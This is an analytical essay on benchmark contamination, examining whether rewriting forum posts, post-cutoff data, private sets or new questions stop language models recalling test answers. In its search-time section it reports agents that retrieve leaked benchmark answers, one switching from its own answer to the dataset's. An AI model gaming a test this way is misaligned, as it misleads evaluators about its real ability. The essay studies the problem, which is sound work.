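None of this shows whether the rewriting prevented recall. A model that had memorised the majority verdict on every post and always gave it would be 5 points off when 95% of the crowd agreed and 45 points off when 55% did. If agreement were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, it would be 25 points off on average, about the same as OpenAI's models. A model that had never seen the posts but could always tell which side was more popular would get the same result.

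### What does a filter that removes 93% leave behind?

The filter in the Moral Dilemma Dataset detects whether a story resembles the forum's posts, not whether the model remembers a thread. According to Russo and colleagues, the posts were newer than the GPT models' training cutoff, so GPT-4o-mini can't have memorised them. It still attributed 92.8% of the retellings to the forum at least once.

Asking three times also makes the filter very strict. If GPT-4o-mini had answered yes at random 58% of the time, only about 7% of posts would have passed. To interpret the figure, we would need to know how often the model answers yes for personal dilemmas from other sources.

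The remaining stories are, by design, the ones least like ordinary r/AmItheAsshole posts. In one of the five published examples, an injured woman struggles with housework while her husband berates her and threatens to leave. She does hardly anything a reader could call unacceptable. In another, two sisters argue over a disciplinary report at work, and it isn't clear which of them wrote the post. Commenters judged the original poster and the models judged the "main actor" of a retelling, so some of their disagreement may come from the rewriting.

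The sample is also oddly balanced. Russo and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into five levels of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%, and each level contains 323 or 324 dilemmas. Real posts are unlikely to divide so evenly, so either someone balanced the sample or the groups are really fifths of a ranking by agreement. In both cases, the average results don't show how well models would agree with the crowd on a typical post.

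### How often does a rewrite change the verdict?

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured this on 2,939 posts from January to March 2025. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash make several versions of each post, and four other models judged them. A flip means that a model's verdict on a rewritten post differed from its most common verdict in three runs on the original.

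Each surface edit removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. For the change of perspective, Gemini retold the post in the first or third person, without forum language. The table gives percentages of verdicts. Its last column covers a test on 100 posts in which the researchers left the post unchanged and only asked for the explanation before the verdict.

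| Model | Original post: three runs not unanimous | Flips after surface edits | Flips after change of perspective | Flips when explanation comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 22.8 |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have no more effect than the models' own inconsistency. That is roughly right, but the comparison is a little generous. Three runs have more chances to disagree than a single run has to differ from the majority. If 8.3% of posts don't get a unanimous verdict, a fourth run would differ from the majority on only about 3% to 6% of posts. Surface edits may therefore have a small effect of their own.

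The 24.3% is an average of 27.3% for third-person versions and 21.3% for first-person versions without forum language, so most of the flips occur even when the narrator stays the same. The researchers also changed the labels from "YTA" or "NTA" for the original posts to options such as "At_Fault" and "Not_At_Fault" for the rewrites. The new labels could account for much of the effect, since merely changing the order of the answer flipped almost as many verdicts.

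Neither flip rate measures recall. A model that rarely changes its verdict after surface edits may be judging consistently, or it may remember the story well enough to recognise it despite a new detail about the weather. A change of perspective could raise the flip rate by stopping the model from using a memory that had guided its verdicts. But the researchers chose recent posts to reduce overlap with training data, and the models still changed their verdicts, so a flip rate of 24% on old posts could also have nothing to do with recall.

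### Training on questions that mean the same

Research on soft contamination concerns semantic duplicates, which are differently worded copies of test questions in the training data. If a model can learn to answer a test question from such a copy, rewording the question may not protect it.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3 for such copies. They converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists, and found the closest matches to each test question. A language model then judged whether the matches were duplicates. The search covered all the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the pretraining data. Although Olmo 3's developers had decontaminated the data, the search found at least one duplicate for every task in MBPP and for 75.9% of a set of Codeforces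 problems.

The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds because its tasks are basic. One task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers have done independently many times. A post about a quarrel over a cat food box is much less likely to have a match that someone wrote independently, although reposts and retellings would count as duplicates.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on copies of half the questions in a test, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves. Besides MBPP, they used MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

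| Test | Before | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Semantic duplicates: trained half | Semantic duplicates: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped about as much as exact copies. On MBPP they helped about half as much on the trained questions, and on ZebraLogic they barely helped. Rewording therefore seems to protect some types of question much more than others. This assumes that memory transfers as easily from an original to its paraphrase as the reverse, which the experiment didn't test.

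The MuSR gains mostly don't come from recalling particular answers, since the model improved just as much on questions from the other half. Its score on a different detective-story test stayed the same, so it seems to have learned how to answer this particular kind of question. Rewriting individual questions can't remove that advantage. A model that has learned how r/AmItheAsshole judges people would similarly keep its advantage on a reworded post.

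In another experiment, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates of MuSR questions. Compared with a model trained on clean data, Olmo 3 scored 16.9 points higher on questions whose duplicates it had seen and 11.4 points higher on the rest. Two Qwen models gained similar amounts. The researchers based the proportion of duplicates on how common duplicates of MBPP tasks were, although Olmo 3's data contained no duplicates of MuSR questions. That proportion is probably far too high for an individual forum story.

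By contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues' much smaller models lost their whole advantage when the test problems were reworded. A more capable model can probably benefit more from a reworded copy.

### Comparing original and rephrased questions

In *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on original and rephrased questions, a control they took from ConStat. They had GPT-4o rephrase 121 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object, such as a matrix with certain properties, and tested 12 models on both versions.

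Only o1-mini did noticeably better on the originals, by 4.0 points with a margin of error of 3.6. One such result among 12 models isn't surprising, because if each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would occur 46% of the time. After correcting for this, Balunović and colleagues found no significant sign of contamination.

Many of the problems already had their numbers changed, which is a stronger defence than rephrasing. The best model, o3-mini, solved 60.5% of the variants on average, but solved every variant of only 41.3% of the problems. This gap doesn't measure recall, because a model that makes occasional slips will often fail at least one of several variants.

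Comparing scores on original and rephrased questions can mislead if rephrasing makes the questions harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used results from models that Dekoninck and colleagues had deliberately contaminated for ConStat. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best ending for a text, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the rephrased version. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) states that a model relying only on reasoning would show no drop on rephrased questions, but applying that standard to HellaSwag would make clean models look heavily contaminated.

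Xiao and Cheng's solution is to subtract the drop that a clean model shows:

effect = (original − rephrased for the tested model) − (original − rephrased for a clean model).

With this correction, the average effect was 18.7 points for models trained on the original test and −1.2 for models trained only on legitimate practice questions. But it was −9.1 for models trained on the *rephrased* test, so the method missed them. It detected them only when the researchers used newly invented questions for comparison. On old forum posts, it would also be hard, as with ConStat, to find comparison models that weren't trained on the forum.

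Xiao and Cheng also ranked 47 public models on the original questions and on rephrased versions, and the two orders were almost the same. This suggests that memory of the exact wording had little effect on the ranking. The order on newly invented questions was also very similar to the original, though slightly less so.

### Giving the model only the name

Another control removes the question and leaves only the detail that identifies it. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used it on CaseHOLD, a legal test made from public court opinions. The model reads a passage that cites an earlier case and chooses which of five legal conclusions the court attributed to that case. Demir tested ten models on four versions of 406 questions, and these are the percentages of correct answers for three of them:

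| Model | Full passage | Fictitious names and citations | Citation removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 74.4 |
| pplx-decider | 90.1 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 34.7 |

Guessing would give 20%, so the two stronger models have learned many of these cases. But no model's score fell by more than 5.7 points when the names and citations were fictitious. Demir concludes that the models have learned much of the case law but don't depend on recalling it to answer.

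The two scores are more informative together than either is alone. The citation-only score shows that the model has useful knowledge, and the anonymised score shows how little its score drops when the names are removed. But a model might also recognise the passage itself, which Demir acknowledges the test can't rule out. The score with neither passage nor citation would be a better baseline than 20%, because some answers may look more plausible than others.

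For r/AmItheAsshole, a tester could give the model only a post's title and ask for the verdict. The model might guess the verdict from a title such as "AITA for hiding my leftovers from my roommate?", so the tester would need to compare the results with those for new posts the model can't have seen. Asking for a detail that isn't in the title, such as the label on the box that held the leftovers, would be a better test of whether the model remembers the post.

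### What rewriting costs

Careful rewriting takes a lot of work. Changing "minimum" to "maximum" in one DS-1000 task required editing every related word, the surrounding code, the solution and the tests. Five people spent about 1,200 hours building the whole benchmark.

Rewriting posts with a language model is much cheaper, but it may drop facts that matter, as Wang found with ELEPHANT's rewritten posts. Two reviewers checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but the researchers acknowledge that a new perspective can subtly change how responsible somebody seems. The crowd voted on the original post, so its verdict may not fit the rewrite. Rewriting only some of the posts would also spoil a comparison between posts from before and after a training cutoff.

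The rewriting model also leaves its own style in the text, and models may respond differently to writing that resembles their own. For this reason, van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't use Gemini to judge posts it had rewritten. In the Moral Dilemma Dataset, GPT-4o-mini retold the posts, chose which to keep and was then one of the models tested. GPT-4o-mini and OpenAI's two other models agreed with people more closely than any other single model did. They may be better at this task, but the study can't rule out that the rewriting favoured them.

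Russo and colleagues release only the retellings, to protect the people who wrote the posts. That is a good reason to rewrite the posts, but without the originals, outsiders cannot test models on both versions.

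## Do posts written after the training cutoff give a clean test?

A tester can try to disguise a thread that may be in a model's training data by rewriting it. The tester can also use threads posted after the model's training cutoff, since the model can't have been trained on them.

Some testers keep only posts from after the cutoff and treat the score on them as clean. Others compare scores on posts from before and after it, and treat a lower score on the newer posts as a sign that the model had memorised some of the older ones. Both methods assume the stated cutoff is correct. The comparison also assumes the older and newer posts are equally difficult.

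### How reliable is the stated date?

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia to show in *Dated Data* that a single date describes a training corpus poorly. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of its most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They then found which month's versions a model predicted best and called that month the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

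Models trained only on the Pile did best on versions of Wikipedia articles from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. The RedPajama model did best on versions from mid-2019, although its corpus includes a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the RedPajama corpus were versions from before 2023. New web crawls pick up many old pages, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies with small differences, such as extra spaces.

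Old copies of a forum in the training data don't contaminate a test on new posts, because a thread from August 2026 can't be in a crawl from 2023. They still affect a comparison between old and new posts. If the corpus contains little text from the last months before the cutoff, the model had little chance to memorise posts from those months. A tester who counts those posts as seen will underestimate the effect of contamination.

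Text from after the stated date is more dangerous, because it can contaminate posts that the tester believes are clean. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimated where models' knowledge ends. They asked 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered reliably in advance, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored the answers, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the scores dropped sharply. These are some of the results:

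| Model | Stated cutoff | Sharp drops in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |

For 20 of the 23 models with a stated cutoff, the last drop came in or before the stated month, which is fairly reassuring. For xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 it came a month or two after the stated month, and for GPT-3.5 it came seven months after. GPT-3.5 apparently had some information about events from the winter after its cutoff.

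An early drop is harder to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with several drops were trained in several stages on different data. But eleven models from nine developers have a drop in the second half of February 2023. It seems unlikely that all nine developers' training data shrank in the same two weeks, so the questions may have become harder then.

An early drop also doesn't show that the model saw no later text. The test measures knowledge of the news, and a developer could add a year of programming threads without adding many newspaper articles. Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help either, since gpt-oss-120b wrongly gave September 2021.

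### Text from after the cutoff

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on February 19, 2026, with a stated training cutoff of January 2025. The International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students, held its 2025 theory exam between those dates, on July 21. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) describes a program that combines several of the model's attempts at each problem. With web search switched off, the program got full marks in all five runs.

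Huang nevertheless warns that the model may have trained on the exam. A stated cutoff usually refers to pretraining, and because pretraining is expensive, developers often build several released models on one pretrained model. They can still use newer material in post-training, for which they want high-quality reasoning problems, and an olympiad exam with published solutions would be a good source.

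This argument is about what developers could do, and Huang has no direct evidence that Google did it. The model's mistakes suggest that it wasn't just reproducing the official solution, though it could have memorized parts of the solution and still made mistakes. In one part of the second problem, five of its 20 separate attempts gave a force the wrong sign, and the program corrected this only by comparing attempts.

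Huang concludes that contamination is possible whenever a test came out before the model. The model's release date is therefore a safer limit than its training cutoff. For a closed model, the tester also has to make sure that the developer hasn't updated it since its release. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, using the release date rules out about a year of posts that the stated cutoff would have allowed.

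A post written after the release can still repeat an old question, as many on r/explainlikeimfive do. Suppose a quarter of new posts repeat old questions, the model recalls the answers to a fifth of those, and it would get 55% right without recall. It then recalls 5% of all the answers, which adds 0.05 × 0.45, or about two percentage points, to a score that appears uncontaminated.

On r/AmItheAsshole, even a completely new post doesn't rule out familiarity with how the forum judges.

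### Does a fall in the score show contamination?

Scores on LiveAoPSBench fell for newer questions, but nobody could tell how much of the fall was due to recall. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) examined this kind of evidence using questions from mathematics and physics papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post new work. Models commonly train on these papers, so we might expect higher scores on questions from papers that appeared before the cutoff.

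The researchers gathered 20,277 papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn theorems from them into questions. They kept 1,643 questions, each with a single answer that required more than five steps of reasoning. They then tested eight models, two from each of four families, with different training cutoffs.

Scores were 2.2 points higher on average for papers from after the cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8 points), although they were expected to fall. The average covers 16 results, one for each model in each subject. Scores rose in 14 of these and fell in two, both in mathematics, by 5.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 3.5 points for o3-mini.

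Zhang and colleagues don't know why the scores rose. They suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which make easier questions. If so, the easier questions could also have hidden a modest benefit from exposure. The interval is probably too narrow, because all eight models answered the same questions.

The researchers then made a different test from the same papers by removing five terms from each abstract and asking models to fill in the blanks. Among papers from an earlier study, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on those published after their cutoffs. Among 400 papers from the new collection, the drop for three models was 0.7 to 2.3 points.

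Those smaller falls could be chance. The 400 papers give 2,000 blanks, and if half come from each side of the cutoff, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 4.4 points. New papers may also use new terms, which would be harder to guess even for a model that had memorised no abstracts. Still, all six models did worse on the newer blanks, whereas most had done better on the newer generated questions.

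Zhang and colleagues next used LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming-competition problems on which earlier work had reported a clear fall in performance after the cutoff. They had o4-mini rewrite 400 problems with new names, settings and test values but the same solution. For example, a problem about two numbers in an array became one about two weights in a list. They tested only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither showed a clear fall on the rewritten problems.

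They rightly conclude that a fall in performance after the cutoff is a fragile signal, but their LiveCodeBench result also gives some support to the usual reading, that models recall the older problems. The fall disappeared when the problems were rewritten with their solutions unchanged. If the newer problems had just been harder, they should have stayed harder after the rewrite. Recall explains the result better, since the rewrite would have removed the advantage on older problems. With only two models and one rewrite, this is suggestive at best.

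The result is much stronger evidence against the opposite inference, that a model whose score doesn't fall is uncontaminated. Someone who had seen only the rewritten problems would have found nothing suspicious, even if the models had trained on every original. Zhang and colleagues say that the lack of a fall doesn't rule out contamination.

They support this with an experiment on OLMo 2 7B, whose training data is public. They chose 40 papers from that data and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one generated question from each. They then ranked 10,000 documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, which keep the paper's original wording, the source paper came first 77.5% of the time and was always in the top three. For the generated questions, it came first 17.5% of the time and was in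 the top three 25% of the time.

Rewording questions doesn't always remove the drop in scores after the cutoff. The researchers also made multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's lists of current events. These questions require a model to know what happened, however they are worded. GPT-4o-mini scored 7.6 points lower on events from after its cutoff, and the gap was still 5.0 points after o4-mini reworded the questions.

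A test can also fail to detect a drop in scores after the cutoff because it has too little data. In *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025) tested models on weekly word puzzles from the American radio network NPR. They thought it quite likely that models had trained on the transcripts, which include the answers, but scores on puzzles from before and after December 2024 didn't differ significantly (p = 0.129).

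The reported statistic matches a comparison of nine models. One new puzzle appears each week and the study was published in 2025, so all nine models must have answered the same small set of recent puzzles. A few unusually easy puzzles could have cancelled out a real fall in performance.

### Comparing two models on the same posts

A tester can partly separate exposure from difficulty by adding a second model with a later cutoff. Suppose that both models trained on a set of old posts, but only the later model trained on a set of newer ones. Their invented scores, in per cent, are:

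| Model | Old posts | New posts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cutoff | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Later cutoff | 74 | 69 | 5 |

The later model trained on both sets, so exposure shouldn't favour either one. Its five-point fall is then an estimate of how much harder the new posts are. The early model's fall includes the same difficulty plus the loss of exposure:

15 = 5 + exposure,

so exposure is worth ten points. Without it, the early model would have scored 60 on the old posts. In terms of the inflation formula, it recalls a share *k* of the old answers for which k × (1 − 0.60) = 0.10, so k is 25%.

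This calculation depends on several assumptions, and each can fail by a few points:

| What might be true instead | Points due to exposure |
|---|---|
| The later model gains 3 points more from exposure on old posts than on new ones | 13 |
| The early model gains 2 points on new posts that repeat old questions | 12 |
| The new posts' difficulty costs the early model 8 points, but the later model only 5 | 7 |
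| The early model loses 4 points on questions that need facts from after its cutoff | 6 |

The later model could well gain more on old posts, because people have had longer to copy them. It could also do better on hard questions if it is the stronger model overall.

New facts cause the most trouble on programming forums. Suppose someone asks about a software library released between the two models' training cutoffs. The later model may have trained on the library's documentation, which is ordinary learning and not contamination, while the earlier model had no data about the library. A tester comparing their scores would mistake the later model's advantage for an effect of training on the thread. Testers can reduce the problem by leaving out questions that need recent knowledge.

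The estimate also needs many posts because it combines four uncertain scores. With 500 posts in each set, the margin of error is about plus or minus eight points if the four errors are independent. The real margin would probably be smaller because both models answer the same posts, so a batch of hard posts would affect both. Sets the size of an AIME exam would be too small to give a useful estimate.

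Neither set of posts ranks the two models fairly. The early model trails its rival by four points on the old posts and by 14 on the new ones, but only the rival trained on the new posts. A fair ranking requires posts written after both models' training cutoffs.

*Test of Time* included two models with different cutoffs from each family, so its monthly scores could support this kind of comparison. The published averages are unsuitable because they split the months at a different point for each model.

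### Fewer new questions, and fewer of them from people

A supply of new posts is no longer guaranteed. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that the site's monthly total peaked at 207,204 in March 2014. The July total was 0.7% of that peak.

Chatbots explain only part of Stack Overflow's decline. It started around 2014, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*, long before people could ask a chatbot for code. Techzine mentions complaints about hostile moderators and a policy of accepting only "high-quality" questions, which makes it hard to attract new users.

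A benchmark maker who turned one question in twenty into a test item would get about 72 items from July 2026. If a model got half of them right, its score would have a margin of error of nearly 12 percentage points. Twelve such months would provide about 865 items and reduce the margin to just over three points. But by then the oldest items would be a year old, and newer models might have trained on them.

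The questions people still post may also differ from older ones. Programmers who ask a chatbot first will tend to post only the questions it couldn't answer. That would make recent questions harder for language models in particular, so scores would fall after the cutoff even without contamination. The two-model comparison corrects for this only if the change affects both models equally. If people mostly use chatbots similar to the early model, its scores will fall further than the other model's, and the tester will mistake the difference for exposure.

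Some recent posts and replies also come from language models. In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted comments written by language models on the forum. It is hard to say how common such posts are across forums, because a good machine-written reply looks much like a person's.

Machine-written replies matter most when they become reference answers. Suppose that a popular chatbot wrote a fifth of the replies in a benchmark of personal advice. The model behind that chatbot agrees with 60% of the human replies, but with 90% of its own. Its score is

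0.80 × 60 + 0.20 × 90 = 66.

The model gains six points without having trained on any of the threads, while a model from another developer may gain nothing. In a mathematics benchmark, the tester can at least check whether a machine-written answer is correct, but there is no such check for a machine-written moral verdict, which also isn't evidence of what a crowd of people thinks.

Choosing newer posts makes this problem worse. Hardly any threads from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contain chatbot replies, but models are most likely to have trained on those threads. If machine-written replies raise scores on recent posts, they can hide the drop that a tester is looking for. A model might even write a new post by retelling an old thread, producing a semantic duplicate with a recent date.

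### When the model can look up the thread

Even posts written after the training cutoff don't give a clean test if the model can search the web and open the thread. Researchers call this search-time contamination, and two groups have measured it.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, for about 3.4% of the questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then found the dataset's answer and switched to it.

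Some questions could be easier both to find and to answer, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the copies on Hugging Face raised the total score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point. Search as a whole helped far more, roughly tripling the score of Perplexity's Deep Research agent.

But blocking one site doesn't remove every copy. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, were lower than with unrestricted search. Later pages had therefore helped, because they contained either leaked answers or useful new information. The filter relies on Perplexity's recorded page dates, so it can miss undated pages.

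Leaks can be much more common on older tests with public answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. For 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent opened a page with both the question and the answer. On the other five benchmarks, this happened for about 1% to 8% of questions.

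The agent does much better once it finds a leaked answer. On MedQA, a test made from medical licensing exams, it had the right answer in 8% of cases when it opened a page with the leaked answer, and in 90% one step later. The 8% figure makes the change look slightly larger than it was, because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it hadn't yet settled on an answer. Finding the question without the answer didn't reliably help.

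The effect on total scores is smaller. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 87.3% overall and about 85% on questions whose answers it hadn't found. If those questions are as hard as the rest, the leaks added a little over two points.

Wang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4% on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to be the difference between the agent's score on all the questions, 24.8%, and its score on those for which its searches returned no suspicious links, 20.8%. But their detector found leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could raise the score by two points at most. The detector may have missed some leaks, or the questions with suspicious links may have been easier.

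A leak can have little effect on a strong model's score. With search, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions and scored 99%, compared with 97% without search.

A different agent, Valyu, found no leaked answers on the same 100 questions, perhaps because it seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. But on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed abstracts, its leak rate was 78%. A search tool that covers Reddit would have the same problem on a benchmark made from Reddit threads.

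Neither study measured how often agents find the source thread of a forum benchmark, but the precautions they tried would work less well on such benchmarks. Blocking Hugging Face keeps agents away from copies of the benchmark file but not from the thread, and if the forum is blocked too, they can still find reposts, news articles and videos. Limiting the search to pages from before the benchmark's release would not help, because the thread is older than the benchmark. The tester would have to set a separate limit for each question, dated just before the question was posted.

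Switching off search removes all these leaks, but then the test no longer measures how well the agent does research. It can still show how much of the agent's score comes from what the model already knows. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports such a check on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Without search tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the tasks. The researchers who ran the check also built LiveBrowseComp, which keeps adding questions about recent information so that a model has to search for the answers.

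## Do private test sets or unanswered questions avoid the problem?

Many benchmark makers keep their questions secret so that nobody can train on them. Secrecy gives a forum benchmark less protection than it seems to, because the posts are already public. If someone picks 1,000 threads from r/AmItheAsshole and never publishes the list, a model may still have trained on those threads before the list existed. It can then recall their verdicts whether or not its developer knows which threads are in the test.

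Keeping the list secret doesn't change the share of the questions the model has seen (*c* in the inflation formula), so the model in the earlier example would still score 68% instead of its true 60%.

A private list of test threads keeps the finished benchmark file out of training data and stops developers from tuning to the test, such as by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it. But developers can't remove test threads from their training data if they don't know which threads those are. For example, OpenAI could delete the threads in its unreleased r/ChangeMyView test from its own corpus, but no other developer could.

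### What would have to be new

A benchmark can rule out recall only if the model has never had access to the answers. MathArena meets this condition by using new competitions, and other testers use posts from after the training cutoff. A benchmark maker could also hire people to write new questions in the style of forum posts, or ask people for real stories they have never published.

New mathematics questions need a writer and someone to check the answer, while new moral dilemmas also need a crowd to judge them. Collecting 50 judgments on each of 500 dilemmas would take 25,000 judgments, and the margin of error on an evenly split verdict would still be about 14 percentage points. If each person judged two dilemmas, as in the experiment by Chen, Shin and colleagues, the tester would need 12,500 people. Their verdicts might also differ from the forum's, because they would not be the same people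 who vote on Reddit.

Invented stories are also less realistic. Someone who has really fallen out with a roommate tends to tell the story to their own advantage. A test of sycophancy needs that slant, and a hired writer has to imitate it.

Real unpublished stories would keep the teller's slant but raise privacy problems. The teller can consent to the story's use, but the other people in it, such as a roommate, usually haven't been asked. The tester also has to store the story and, to test a closed model, send it to the model's provider. Removing identifying details helps but can change who seems to be at fault.

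In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten mathematics questions from their own research that they had solved but not published. They posted encrypted answers and made them readable about a week later. They estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few such questions a year.

Even these questions weren't entirely new to the web. One contributor had put a short sketch of the proof on his homepage, and an OpenAI model cited it as a complete proof. A model solved another question better than its contributor had, and the contributor then found the main idea of the model's solution in an existing paper. People who offer a tester a dispute they think is unpublished may also have forgotten that they once described it on another site.

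The second round was more formal and took much more work. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, recruited 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions from four AI systems, with at least two referees for each solution. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Three systems solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar problem, and several solutions copied the author's terminology without citing the paper. The systems could download papers during the test, so they may have found the proof then rather than recalled it from training. Either way, keeping a question unpublished doesn't stop systems from using closely related published work.

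### A private twin of a public test

GSM1k is the best example to follow for a private set of newly written questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned its 1,205 problems to match GSM8K, the public test of school-level word problems, and describe the work in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Having seen GSM8K should raise a model's score mainly on that test, whereas general skill at such problems should help equally on both.

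Writers looked at three GSM8K problems of a given difficulty and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a quality audit. The researchers then dropped 170 of these so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

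"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" checked how similar its new test was to GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new test may have been slightly easier. Two older models that hadn't trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both.

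Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Nearly every version of Mistral's models and Microsoft's Phi models scored lower, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had little or no drop. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Chance could produce a gap of 3 or 4 points for a single model scoring around 70%, so the pattern across families is more convincing than most of the individual results.

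The leading models may have seen GSM8K even though their gaps were small. They could already solve nearly all the problems, so they may have had little to gain from recall. Zhang and colleagues think this explanation is more likely, partly because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap. Mistral seems unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

A large gap doesn't have to come from recall either. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's gap with the probability the model assigned to the text of GSM8K and found a rank correlation of only 0.36. The Llemma models, whose public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, had almost no gap. Another model had one of the largest gaps, although it gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models on material similar to GSM8K or chosen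 the final version by its GSM8K score.

ConStat and the ordering test gave opposite results for Mistral 7B, which fits this interpretation. GSM1k is therefore best treated as a measure of how much of a GSM8K score fails to carry over to new problems, whatever the cause.

A comparable set of new stories would be harder to make for r/AmItheAsshole. The stories would have to match the old ones in topic, in how badly people behaved and in how evenly the crowd split. The writers would have no measure like the number of solution steps to help them do this.

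### Questions reach the developer during the test

To test a closed model, the tester has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues did so believing that companies don't usually train on such data. As a precaution, they held back a few finished problems to use if the others leaked. They also committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025.

In the first round of First Proof, the mathematicians turned off the setting that let companies train on their chats. As they read the companies' terms, Google would still keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. In the second round, they screened problems under "zero data retention", which means the company doesn't store the text. They left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of the screening because it wasn't available on those terms.

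When a tester runs a closed model on private questions, its developer receives the questions. It doesn't receive the reference answers, which limits how much the questions help it, but it could have experts answer them or collect similar training material. The questions are therefore certain to be new to the model only the first time they are used, and after that the tester has to trust the company not to have used them for training. A tester can avoid this with an open-weight model by running it on their own computers.

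### Who else has the answers?

Some developers can also have more access to a private test than others. This happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still completing. Other developers had no such access.

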